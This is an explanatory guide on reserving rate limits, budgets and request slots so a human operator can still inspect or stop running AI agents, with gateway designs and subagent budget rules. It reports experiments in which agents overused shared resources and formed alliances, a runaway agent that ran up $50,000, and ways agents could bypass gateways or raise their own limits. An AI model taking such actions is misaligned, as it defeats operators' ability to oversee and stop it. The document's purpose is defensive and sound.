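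On Team and Enterprise plans, a member without billing access has to ask an administrator. The `/usage-credits` command sends that request, but according to Anthropic it works only from an interactive session, not from Remote Control, which an operator away from the desk might be using. A colleague's seat has its own allowance, so it may be a quicker way to reach a working model.

Teams in a ChatGPT workspace can share a single pool of credits. In OpenAI's credit-based plans, an administrator can block further use once those credits run out, so one team's agents could leave another team's operator without service. Tasks already in progress may still finish.

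### The separate credit for automated use

In 2026 Anthropic came close to separating agents' usage from people's on its subscriptions. Use of third-party agents such as OpenClaw had surged, and many subscribers ran them around the clock on flat-rate plans. Anthropic restricted these tools early in the year, citing the strain on its systems, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press.

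On 13 May Anthropic announced a different approach. From 15 June, automated use would draw on its own monthly credit, and interactive use would keep the existing limits. The credit would cover programs built with the Agent SDK (Anthropic's toolkit for building agents), the `claude -p` command (which runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard), Claude Code's automated jobs on GitHub, and third-party apps built on the SDK. gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, listed the credit as $20 a month on Pro, $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, and $20 or $100 per seat on Team plans.

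The attraction for an operator was that an automated agent could have used up its credit without touching the chat allowance. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reported that, with pay-as-you-go billing turned off, automated use would have stopped until the next billing cycle. The operator could still have opened a chat and asked what had happened.

The objection was to the price, because Anthropic planned to charge automated use at full API rates. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that runs such agents, called this "a major cost increase" and estimated that subscriptions had been subsidising agent use by a factor of roughly 15 to 30. Zed had a commercial interest and didn't show its calculation, but The Decoder also expected the credit to cover much less work than the old allowance. In the running example, $200 would run twenty agents for five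 hours.

The separation would also have been incomplete, because Anthropic divided usage by program. Someone could start an interactive Claude Code session and leave a dozen subagents working unattended, and their usage would still have counted as interactive. Zed told customers who wanted to keep their subscription limits to run Anthropic's own command-line tool inside the editor. Anyone who took that advice to save money would have put the agents back on the operator's allowance.

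Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, about two hours after announcing that it had taken effect, according to 字母榜. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed that automated use would still count toward subscription limits.

In October the company added a narrower benefit, monthly API credits, to its Max, Ultra and Team plans but not to Pro. The credits pay for automated use only when the program runs with an API key from an organisation linked to the plan. A program signed in with the subscription still draws on the shared allowance. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists the same $100 and $200 a month for the two Max plans, and a pool of up to $500 a month for Team seats.

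A subscriber can therefore set up the separation now by giving the agents an API key from the linked organisation and keeping the operator signed in with the plan. Everyone with a key in that organisation shares the same credits. When those run out, the agents use any balance the organisation has bought, or stop if there is none.

An operator with a separate Claude subscription can still easily spend the agents' balance by accident. Anthropic warns that if the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is set on a machine, Claude Code uses that key instead of the subscription. An operator who logs in to the agents' machine and opens Claude Code to repair their work may therefore draw on the agents' balance while the full subscription allowance goes unused.

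## Setting aside the operator's share

An operator who knows which limits the agents share can set aside part of each limit in four ways. The operator can use a separate account, or split the shared account into fixed parts for the operator and the agents. The operator can also cap the agents' use and leave the rest of the account free, or reserve a part that the agents may borrow while the operator is idle.

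The table compares them for the running example, where the account allows 200,000 input tokens a minute and the operator wants 40,000 of them.

| Arrangement | Extra cost | What sits idle | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | A second account to fund and maintain | The second account, most of the time | Strongest, as long as no agent has its key |
| Fixed partition | None | The operator's 40,000 when unused, and the agents' 160,000 once they stop | Good, but the operator never gets more than 40,000 |
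| Ceiling on the agents | None | Up to 40,000 while the agents are at their ceiling | Good if every agent is under a ceiling, and the operator gets all 200,000 once the agents stop |
| Reserve with borrowing | Usually a program to manage the lending | Very little | Depends on how quickly the agents give capacity back, and fails for money |

### A separate account

A second pay-as-you-go account costs almost nothing while nobody uses it. However, Anthropic may place organisations that are new or have little usage history in an Evaluation tier, whose limits start below the standard ones and rise as the organisation builds a history. An account kept only for emergencies builds hardly any history, so its limits may still be low when an emergency comes. Using the account for some routine work, such as a daily summary of the agents' logs, builds that history and confirms that the key still works.

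Separate machines do not provide the same protection. *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends running high-priority agents on their own infrastructure so that background agents can't use up their resources. It also warns that everything in an account shares the same model capacity in Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. An operator's tools could therefore run on idle machines and still have every model request refused. AWS's remedy is Provisioned Throughput, a fixed amount of model capacity that the customer pays for even when it goes unused.

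Within one account, a company can partly separate the operator's rate limits from the agents' in two ways, though neither protects the monthly budget. Anthropic's fast mode, which makes certain models respond more quickly, has its own rate limits. If every agent runs at standard speed, an operator who reviews logs in fast mode doesn't compete with them for tokens per minute. The company can also move bulk work, such as labelling ten thousand documents, to Anthropic's Message Batches API, which processes large sets of requests in the background under separate rate limits. An agent that needs each reply before its next step would be very slow if it used this API.

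### Partitions and ceilings

Either a partition or a ceiling can hold the agents to 160,000 tokens a minute while they run. Once the operator stops them, a ceiling lets the operator use the full 200,000 tokens a minute, whereas a partition still limits the operator to 40,000 and leaves the other 160,000 unused.

The same applies to money. Suppose the company allows the agents $850 of the monthly $1,000, and the operator stops them when they have spent $400. A partition leaves the operator $150, whereas a ceiling leaves $600. A partition protects the agents' share from the operator, which could matter if the operator's repair tool runs out of control, but a ceiling is usually the better choice for override.

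#### Adding up the ceilings

Anthropic's workspace limits cap how much a workspace can use. In the company's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000. The other 10,000, plus whatever that workspace leaves unused, stays available to the other workspaces.

That protects the operator only if no other workspace can use the 10,000. One forgotten group of agents in a workspace without its own limit can use up the operator's share. Capping every other workspace isn't enough either if the caps add up to the full limit.

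| Agent workspaces | Left for the operator when all are busy |
|---|---|
| One held to 30,000 | 10,000 |
| One held to 30,000 and one to 10,000 | 0 |
| One held to 30,000 and one with no ceiling | 0 |
| One held to 20,000 and one to 12,000 | 8,000 |

If the organisation's limit is *L* and the agents' workspaces have ceilings *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the operator's reserve is *L* − (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + …). The sum should also include the ceilings of workspaces that colleagues use for ordinary work, because their requests draw on the same limit.

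The company has to set aside a share for the operator under each kind of limit. Anthropic's example organisation also has a limit of 8,000 output tokens a minute. If the company caps the agents' input but not their output, the agents can use all 8,000, and the model then can't answer the operator's questions, however much input is left.

Agents also need to be in named workspaces, where their rate can be capped. Anthropic does not allow separate rate limits on the default workspace, so agents left there can use the organisation's full rate. Using named workspaces also avoids the gaps in the default workspace's spend limit.

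Monthly ceilings add up in the same way. According to Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, a workspace that reaches its spending limit loses API access until the next month, unless an administrator raises the limit. Workspaces have no monthly limit by default, so a new workspace can spend the operator's reserve until somebody sets a limit. Anthropic also lets an administrator cap how much of the organisation's balance a single product, its Slack agent Claude Tag, can use each month.

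### Sizing a rate reserve

Suppose the operator wants a model to read the latest 8,000 tokens of each of the twenty agents' logs, which is enough to see what they are all doing. That takes 160,000 tokens. The table shows how long the account needs, starting from an empty bucket, to supply tokens for this check and for the full 2-million-token review.

| Tokens a minute for the operator | Latest 8,000 from each agent | Full review |
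|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 40,000 | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100,000, with ten agents stopped | 96 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 200,000, with all agents stopped | 48 seconds | 10 minutes |

An operator has to reserve a fifth of the account's rate limit permanently to complete the short review in four minutes while the agents run. If the operator stops the agents first, the same review takes 48 seconds and needs no rate reserve. The reserve therefore only has to cover what the operator needs to know before deciding to stop them.

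The operator may need only a small share. If one agent looks suspicious, reading its latest 8,000 tokens takes 24 seconds at 20,000 tokens a minute. In general, the reserve can be set by dividing the number of tokens the operator must read by the longest acceptable wait. Reading 8,000 tokens in half a minute requires 16,000 tokens a minute, or 8% of the account's limit.

An empty bucket is also the worst case. If the company limits the agents to 160,000 tokens a minute and the operator has sent nothing recently, even a burst from the agents leaves 40,000 of the bucket's 200,000 tokens. The operator can then have five of the twenty logs read immediately and wait only for the other fifteen. This doesn't work if the provider enforces the limit over a few seconds, because then there is no large balance to draw on.

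### Sizing a reserve of money

A reserve of money has to last until the cap resets. If the company reserves $150 of its $1,000, the agents can spend $850. At $40 an hour, they stop after 21 hours 15 minutes instead of 25 hours.

A full review followed by a long repair costs about $11, so $150 covers thirteen of them. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agents go wrong and how much of the repair needs a model. A company could manage with much less if its operator mostly restores files from backups, but might need more if it would have a model check every change made overnight. After the first few incidents, the company will be able to estimate the amount better than it could in advance.

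The agents' ceiling also needs a margin, because the company still pays for requests that are running when the agents reach the ceiling, and the provider may count some spending late. The margin is the maximum number of simultaneous requests times the maximum cost of one request, plus the agents' spending per minute times the delay in minutes.

In the running example, twenty ordinary requests of 10,000 tokens cost a total of 67 cents. If each agent can send its whole 100,000-token session, twenty requests cost $6.67. A ten-minute delay, like the one Google warns of, adds $6.67 when the agents spend $40 an hour. To be sure of keeping $150, the company would set the agents' ceiling at about $836 instead of $850, and the agents would stop twenty minutes earlier.

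#### The $50,000 accounting agent

Agents can sometimes spend far faster than that. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes one case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) brought it into the news in September 2026. As Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a global financial-services company had an agent correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making over 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

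Those figures work out to at least 250 calls and $833 a minute. At that rate, the agent would spend the running example's whole monthly budget in 72 seconds. If the provider took ten minutes to enforce the agents' ceiling, the agents would overspend by more than $8,000, using up the $150 reserve in the first eleven seconds.

Each call cost about $3.33, a hundred times as much as an ordinary request in the running example. One agent waiting for a large model's reply after every step could hardly make four such calls a second, so it probably sent many calls in parallel, or some of the charges came from other cloud services. Churchill describes the charges only as "high-cost API calls." The exact numbers may not be reliable, because Churchill is retelling a case about an unnamed company and runs a small firm that operates its own agents.

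This account shows that the margin has to reflect the fastest the agents could spend, which may be far above their average. A reserve would not have stopped this agent's loop, though, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent locked anyone out. A rate limit keeps the maximum spending rate low. In the running example, the agents can't send more than 200,000 uncached input tokens a minute, which cost about 67 cents including output, so even a ten-minute delay uses little of the reserve. An agent with access to paid services outside that limit needs a separate ceiling for them.

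### Sizing reserved slots

Some accounts limit how many requests can run at once. On these accounts, the operator needs enough reserved slots that one is usually free. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved the same problem for telephone lines in 1917.

Erlang's formula, known as Erlang B, starts from the load, which is the number of requests per minute times the minutes each one takes. An operator who sends six requests an hour, each lasting a minute, creates a load of 0.1. With a load of *a* and *n* reserved slots, the chance that a new request finds all of them busy is

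*B* = (*aⁿ*/*n*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aⁿ*/*n*!)

At a load of 0.1, the chance of a refusal with one slot is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%. Adding a second slot cuts it to 0.005 ÷ 1.105, or 0.45%.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that the system refuses those it can't serve immediately. The second assumption matters little here. If the system instead queues the operator's requests until a slot is free, the chances of a wait are 10% and 0.48%.

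The first assumption matters more, because operators don't send requests at random. An operator who sees something alarming may send twenty requests within five minutes. If each takes half a minute to process, ten minutes of work arrives in five minutes, a load of 2.

| Load | One slot | Two slots | Three slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, occasional questions | 9.1% | 0.45% | 0.02% |
| 0.5, steady checking | 33% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
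| 2, an emergency | 67% | 40% | 21% |

At a load of 2, six reserved slots are needed to bring the chance that none is free down to about 1%, and the chance is higher if the twenty requests arrive in the same second. But in an emergency the operator can stop the agents and use their slots, so two reserved slots are a reasonable start for an operator who asks occasional questions while the agents run. On an account with twenty slots, that leaves eighteen for the agents.

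### Lending the reserve to the agents

The obvious objection is that a reserve wastes capacity. An operator may need those two slots for only a few minutes a day, and if agents could keep them busy the rest of the time, the company gives up a tenth of its possible work.

The objection is weaker where money is the tighter limit. In the running example, holding the agents to 160,000 tokens a minute cuts their spending to $32 an hour, so $850 lasts about 26 and a half hours instead of 21 and a quarter, and the agents do the same amount of work but finish later. But when an account has plenty of money and a tight limit on slots or tokens per minute, an unused reserve does reduce how much work gets done. The usual solution is to let the agents borrow the reserve while the operator is away.

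#### How Kubernetes lends capacity

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, has a detailed system for reserving capacity. Its API server, which receives commands from people and programs, can run only a limited number of requests at once. The design proposal, *KEP-1040* (2019), uses the name "Deployment of Doom" for a bug that was one early reason to divide up that capacity. The bug made a built-in program send requests in a tight loop, much as a runaway agent might.

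Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, the guide to the finished system, uses the word "seat" for a slot. The server assigns each request to a priority level, and the administrator gives each level a number of shares. From these the server works out the level's limits:

1. The nominal limit is the server's total seats times the level's shares, divided by all shares and rounded up.
2. The lendable seats are a set percentage of the nominal limit.
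3. The minimum is the nominal limit minus the lendable seats. Other levels can't borrow these.
4. The maximum is the nominal limit plus the most that the level may borrow, which is a second percentage. If the administrator sets none, the level may borrow whatever the others can lend.

The default shares add up to 245, so on a server with 245 seats each share is worth one seat. Three of the default levels then look like this:

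| Priority level | Typical requests | Nominal seats | Lendable | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leader-election | Built-in programs choosing which copy is in charge | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| global-default | Commands typed by ordinary users | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| workload-low | Most programs running on the cluster | 100 | 90% | 10 |

The nominal limits for leader elections, ordinary users and background programs differ by up to a factor of ten, but all three have the same guaranteed minimum, which is what remains of each limit after lending. An operator who looked only at the nominal limits would think that ordinary users had twice the protection of leader elections and that background programs had ten times as much.

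On this server, an operator without administrator rights can count on 10 of 245 seats, about 4%, and has to share them with every other ordinary user. An agent that signs in as an ordinary user competes for the same seats. (Kubernetes exempts its most privileged administrators from the limits.)

The cap on borrowing has a separate purpose. According to the proposal, administrators sometimes want a priority level to be "a deliberate jail" for requests that are heavier than the server estimates, and unlimited borrowing would let those requests take capacity from other levels. A cap suits AI agents well, since one agent's request may carry 10,000 tokens and the next 100,000. The default levels have no borrowing cap, so an administrator who wants to confine agents has to set one.

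Every ten seconds the server adjusts the limits to recent demand. When a level's demand rises, it can reclaim the seats it lent at the next adjustment. When demand falls, the server lowers its estimate of that demand slowly, by half in about five minutes. Agents therefore don't regain all the borrowed seats as soon as an operator pauses, for example to spend two minutes reading an answer before sending another request.

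#### A guaranteed share of a model

DataRobot, which sells a platform for running AI models and agents, applies the idea to requests or tokens per minute. Its *Configure Workload capacity* page explains that an administrator can guarantee a percentage of a model's capacity to a particular agent, user or group. The page calls a reservation a "floor, not a ceiling", because its holder can often use more when there is spare capacity.

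The guarantee takes effect only when total use passes a threshold the administrator chooses. With a capacity of 200,000 tokens a minute and a threshold of 80%, that happens at 160,000. DataRobot doesn't work out the capacity, so the administrator has to enter it. If someone enters 400,000 for a model that can handle only 200,000, the threshold becomes 320,000. Use never gets that high, so the operator's guarantee never takes effect, though a load test would reveal the mistake.

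DataRobot also warns that changes to rate limits may take a few minutes to apply, so an operator can't count on raising their own share once an emergency has begun.

#### Lending the refill but keeping the balance

A system can lend out almost all of the operator's share of a rate limit and still have tokens ready. This requires a gateway, a program that handles every model request and can delay or refuse it.

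The gateway admits an agent's request only if at least 40,000 tokens would remain in the bucket afterwards. The agents can still use the full refill of 200,000 tokens a minute, so they lose almost no capacity over an hour, but they can't empty the bucket in a burst.

When the operator asks for the latest 8,000 tokens from all twenty agents, the first five requests go through at once. The balance is now below 40,000, so the gateway holds back the agents, and the operator gets the whole refill of 3,333 tokens a second. The other fifteen requests need 120,000 tokens, which the refill supplies in 36 seconds. With a permanent reserve of 40,000 tokens a minute instead, all twenty requests would take four minutes starting from an empty bucket, and the agents would lose a fifth of their capacity all day.

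The gateway needs an up-to-date count of the remaining tokens. Anthropic reports this number with each response, rounded to the nearest thousand, but other requests may have used some of those tokens by the time the report arrives, so the gateway should also keep its own count. Any agent that can bypass the gateway and reach the provider directly can use up all the remaining tokens.

### When borrowed capacity comes back too late

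Lent slots take longer to recover than tokens. Suppose a gateway follows the Kubernetes rules and divides twenty slots between the agents, who get eighteen, and the operator, who gets two, one of which can be lent. While the operator is away, the agents run nineteen requests. When the operator returns and sends two requests, the first starts immediately in the slot that can't be lent, but the second may wait up to ten seconds for the gateway's next adjustment.

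In Kubernetes the wait then ends, even if the agents' nineteenth request is still running. Each priority level starts requests according to its own limit, so the server can briefly run 21 requests on 20 seats. A model provider that allows only 20 will refuse the extra one, so the operator has to wait until one of the agents' requests finishes.

How long that takes depends on the length and timing of the requests. If each lasts a minute and they end at scattered times, one of the nineteen ends about every three seconds. But if a lead agent has just started nineteen subagents on requests that each last five minutes, the operator may wait nearly five minutes for the second slot. Cutting off a running request would free the slot sooner, but the agent would lose that work. An operator who can't accept the longest wait should set aside enough slots for override and never let agents borrow them.

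Under a total cap the wait can last weeks. If the agents borrow the operator's $150 on the second of the month, the operator has nothing for the next four weeks, so the company should not lend out that reserve until near the end of the month. At $40 an hour, $150 lasts the agents 3 hours 45 minutes. If the company releases the money that long before the cap resets, the agents can use all of it, and the operator is locked out for less than four hours even if the agents spend it in the first minute.

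## Holding agents to their share

A ceiling of 160,000 tokens a minute keeps 40,000 free for the operator only if the agents stay under it. The operator could state the limit in the agents' instructions and trust them to follow it, or have a program refuse requests above it. Trusting the agents would be simpler, and several experiments from 2026 give some idea of how well that might work.

### Leaving the division to the agents

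Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to 20 or less, the agents got what they asked for. If they came to more, the server cut every request, so that an agent asking for *x* received

*x* × (20 ÷ total requested)²

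If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4, but if they all ask for 8, their requests total 40 and each gets only 2. Asking for 8 is still each agent's best move, whatever the others do. For example, when the other four ask for 4, an agent that asks for 8 gets about 5.6 and leaves them with 2.8 each.

The researchers tried three sets of instructions: one put the agent's own results first, one put staying under the limit first, and one set no priority. None of them prevented overload, even though the agents saw a report of the cuts after every round. Overload was worst when the agent's own results came first. The researchers ran each version only three times.

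In another of their experiments, agents A, B and C queued for one processor. Each needed ten hours, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that had just finished the first part of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B, and "Creating an ally" appears as a reason in several logs. When the move was free, A and C tended to take all 20 cheap hours, and B did not finish. The alliance had a benefit, because under the plain queue none of the three could have afforded to finish. But an operator should not give agents control of a queue that the operator also has to wait in.

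Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. An agent won a point for requesting when there was enough for all who asked, or for holding back when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents couldn't communicate. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25%, because three or more agents ask in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

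The comparison between large and small models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the runs also differed in the personalities the agents were told to adopt and in how the researchers added randomness. In some runs, the researchers reversed 15% of the agents' decisions, which would cause overload in about a fifth of rounds even if the agents had split the supply perfectly. With three agents and one unit of supply, agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, while those told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

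Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven very small models. When the supply covered fewer than about half of them, varied models that learned from their results overloaded it more often than a simple population that made random requests at a matching rate. When the supply was ample, the learning models almost never overloaded it. But these models only predicted the next number in a list of past demand, and separate code turned the prediction into a decision, so the result may not apply to agents that can reason about a limit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of models failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier test.

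Operators can't use these experiments to estimate how often coding agents would exceed a token limit. The models are old or tiny, the larger ones were run only a few times, and no experiment included a human who needed part of the supply. The results suggest that good instructions reduce overuse but don't eliminate it. A program can easily eliminate it. In Mori and Johnson's game, which has four agents and two units, a program could serve two agents in one round and the other two in the next without ever overloading the supply.

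### Putting the gateway out of the agents' reach

The gateway that enforces the agents' ceiling holds the provider's key and gives each agent its own key that only the gateway accepts. An agent that finds the provider's key can bypass the gateway, and one that can edit the gateway's configuration can raise its own ceiling. Coding agents routinely read files and run commands, so the gateway should run on a separate machine, or at least under a user account that the agents can't use.

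Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own limits. Ellipsis, a service that runs agents, lets only signed-in owners and administrators change spending settings, according to its *Account settings* page. API keys and agent session credentials can't be used to change them. Docker permanently ends an agent's run when it reaches its budget, and raising the budget means editing a configuration file. This protects the operator only if the agent can't write to that file.

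Anthropic can enforce a budget on each agent session it hosts. When a session reaches its budget, it finishes the request in progress and then pauses. It resumes automatically when someone changes or removes the budget, so an operator who raises the budget just to ask the agent a question may also restart the agent's work.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose an agent in the running example sends a request of 10,000 tokens. The agents have used 145,000 of their 160,000 tokens this minute and $400 of their $850 this month. The gateway then does the following:

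1. It identifies the agent by its key, and not by a name written in the request, which any agent could copy.
2. It looks up every limit that applies to the agent and to the group.
3. It estimates the cost. It can count the input, but it doesn't know how long the reply will be, so it assumes the longest reply the request allows. Say that comes to 5 cents.
4. It checks that 10,000 tokens and 5 cents are available, and subtracts both in the same operation.
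5. It sends the request to the provider.
6. When the provider reports the true cost, say 3.3 cents, the gateway returns the other 1.7 cents to the agents' budget.

The agents have now used 155,000 tokens, so another request of 10,000 would have to wait until enough tokens refilled. If the money runs out instead, the gateway should refuse the request with a different error, because waiting will not help.

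Step 1 is more complicated when an agent works for several people. The recommended setup in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, is for the agent to identify itself with its own credentials and pass on the name of the user whose budget should be charged. If the gateway accepts that name without checking it, a faulty agent can charge its work to the wrong budget, including the operator's.

Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, measured how much steps 3 and 6 matter. They built a gate that checks each call before sending it, and tested it against a simulated model provider whose replies varied in length. When the gate estimated usage from the input alone, the provider rejected 39% of requests. Correcting the count afterwards cut that to 6%. Assuming the longest possible reply and then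 returning the unused amount cut it to 3.6% and used 94% of the limit. Without returning the unused amount, the same method used only 74%.

Estimates that are much too high can also hold back requests that would fit under a rate limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a budget program whose default estimates were typically four to six times the actual amount. This hardly matters for a monthly budget, because the excess soon comes back. But if the gateway counted each 10,000-token request as 50,000 against a rate limit, only three would fit under the agents' ceiling until the first replies arrived. Counting with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brought Khan's estimates close to the actual amount but added about one to two seconds to each request.

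#### Where a delayed request waits

Companies often run agents' jobs on a fixed number of workers, each of which handles one job at a time. If a worker holds a job while the job waits for tokens, twenty delayed agents can occupy twenty workers. An operator then can't start a log review that runs on the same workers, even with 40,000 tokens a minute reserved. Kosorin and colleagues' gate instead returns the job to a timer and frees the worker. In their test with three priority levels, this reduced the average time each call occupied a worker by 63%.

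#### When the gateway loses count

The gate that Kosorin and colleagues built fails open, meaning that it lets every call through if it can't reach its shared count. This keeps work going but leaves the agents without a limit while the fault lasts. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns of a similar gap. The gateway checks budgets against spending recorded in a database, so without a database it can't enforce any of them, and it gives no error for the overall budget.

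For override, it would be better for a gateway that loses track of usage to refuse the agents' requests and still pass on the operator's. The agents would lose some working time, but letting their requests through could use up the operator's reserve just when something has gone wrong.

### Charging subagents to their parent

Suppose the company divides the agents' $850 equally among the twenty, giving each $42.50. If the gateway gives every new agent the same amount and each of the twenty starts five subagents, there are 120 agents with budgets totaling $5,100. The account has only $1,000, so the budgets no longer protect anything.

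A subagent's budget therefore has to come out of its parent's. *Agent Contracts* and a later work on code-writing agents both use this rule.

In *Agent Contracts* (2026), the budgets that an agent hands to its workers must together stay within its own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) writes the condition as a sum. If an agent has budget *B*, spends *c* itself and gives its subagents *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, then

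*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … ≤ *B*

An agent with $42.50 that has spent $10 and given three subagents $8 each has $8.50 left. A subagent with no subagents of its own can spend at most its $8, so the agent and its three subagents can together spend at most $42.50. The same reasoning applies at each level above, so the total never exceeds the first agent's budget, however many subagents there are and however often they retry.

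To charge subagents' use to their parents, the gateway needs a record of which agent started which. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on the number of calls and the dollars spent in a session. The gateway matches requests to a session by an identifier sent with each one, which an administrator can make compulsory. But if a subagent can send a new identifier, it may get a new allowance, so the group also needs a ceiling tied to its keys. The group ceiling protects the operator, while charging subagents to their parents mainly stops one agent from using up the others' share.

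#### Two ways to spend the same money twice

If several subagents draw on one budget at once, the gateway must check the balance and subtract the job's cost in a single operation. Suppose $8 is left and two subagents each try to start a $6 job. If both checks happen before either subtraction, both jobs start and the subagents spend $12. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They overspent in none of 30 runs with a lock that let only one subagent use the balance at a time.

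Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports on 21 software projects. Eleven of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue concern agents that delegate to other agents. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that these problems recur but not how common they are.

Refunds can cause the other kind of double spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that stops receiving messages from a worker, treats it as failed and returns its budget to the parent. If the worker was only slow, it goes on to spend budget that the parent has already given to another worker. The gateway can avoid this by revoking the first worker's key before issuing the refund, and withholding the cost of any request still running.

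### What late counting does to a reserve

Some gateways subtract tokens only after the model replies. LiteLLM's *Dynamic TPM/RPM Allocation* explains how an administrator can reserve shares of a model's capacity, which requires a paid licence. The gateway counts requests before it sends them, so request limits are exact, but it records tokens only when a response is complete and lets requests already in progress finish.

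Suppose twenty agents each send a 10,000-token request at the start of a minute. The gateway counts tokens only when replies come back, so its count is still zero and it admits all twenty requests. They use the account's whole 200,000 tokens, including the 40,000 reserved for the operator. A gateway that subtracted each request's tokens from the agents' 160,000 before forwarding it would have admitted sixteen requests and held back four.

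LiteLLM also lets callers borrow idle capacity until total use reaches a threshold. It then holds each group to its share, but doesn't take back what a group has already borrowed. In LiteLLM's example, two teams each have half of 1,000 tokens a minute. With the threshold at 50%, each team gets about 500 when both are busy. At 80%, the first team takes about 600 before the limits apply, and the second gets about 420.

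In the running example, the threshold should therefore be no higher than the agents' 80% share. At 95%, the agents could use 190,000 tokens before the gateway held them back, leaving the operator 10,000. If the gateway runs on several machines, each may rely on a stored reading of total use that is up to 60 seconds old by default, so the limits may take effect up to a minute late. The administrator can shorten that interval or turn off the stored reading.

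Limiting the number of requests gets around late counting. If no agent request exceeds 10,000 tokens, sixteen requests a minute can use at most 160,000. This works only if request size is also capped, since two requests with 100,000-token sessions would use the full 200,000.

Kosorin and colleagues included LiteLLM in their tests. When reply lengths varied, the simulated provider rejected about 35% of the requests sent through LiteLLM, compared with 6% of those sent through their own gate. However, they gave each customer a fixed share of the limit, so they did not test LiteLLM's priority reservation.

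### HiveMind

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran eleven Claude Code agents through one Anthropic key and one network proxy (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). The agents were writing scripts to demonstrate security flaws. Three failed partway through, each after using about 45,000 tokens, and their work was lost. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, though they don't report trying it. Two agents failed when their connections were reset and one because of a server error, so the cause may have been the proxy rather than a usage limit.

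They then built HiveMind, a gateway that runs on the agents' machine and combines five mechanisms:

1. It limits how many requests can run at once, to five by default for Anthropic.
2. It tracks the remaining rate limit from the provider's responses and its own count, and pauses agents when little is left.
3. It adjusts the number of simultaneous requests, raising it slowly while responses are fast and halving it after an error or a slowdown. If half of the last 20 requests fail, it rejects everything for ten seconds and then tries one request.
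4. It gives each agent a token budget. At 85% the agent receives a warning. At 100% HiveMind saves the agent's state to disk and stops it.
5. It orders waiting tasks by priority, then by estimated size, then by age.

HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so the agents never see the error.

The budget rule would suit an operator well. An agent with a $42.50 budget that spends $2 an hour would have $6.38 left when it reached 85% of its budget. That would give a little over three hours' warning before the stop, and the operator could still inspect the saved state afterward. The rule would help more if the warning also went to the operator.

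The ten-second pause is less helpful because it applies to every request through HiveMind. An operator who steps in because the agents' requests are failing might be blocked too. HiveMind also offers its controls as tools for agents, including `hm.budget`, `hm.priority` and `hm.config`. The operator should withhold those three, or an agent may be able to change its own limits.

#### What the tests measured

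The main tests used a simulated provider, with and without HiveMind:

| Test | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected errors | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| No injected errors | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| No injected errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| No injected errors | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the April incident | 11 | 73% | 18% |
| Tight limit and frequent errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
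| Sudden slowdowns | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The simulated agents died at the first error they couldn't recover from, which helps explain the 100% failure rates. The replay was also much harsher than the real incident, in which 27% of the agents died.

Agyemang and colleagues then repeated the replay with parts of HiveMind switched off. Without retries, seven of the eleven agents died. With only the limit on simultaneous requests, nine died. Removing that limit alone made no difference. Retries mattered most, as expected when a single error kills an agent. The complete system lost no agents in this series but 18% in the earlier one, so a difference of one or two agents may be chance.

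HiveMind's evaluation includes no test without its budgets or without its priority queue, the two mechanisms that matter most for override. In a trial with real models running on local machines, every agent finished with or without HiveMind, but the trial does show that the gateway adds less than three milliseconds to a request.

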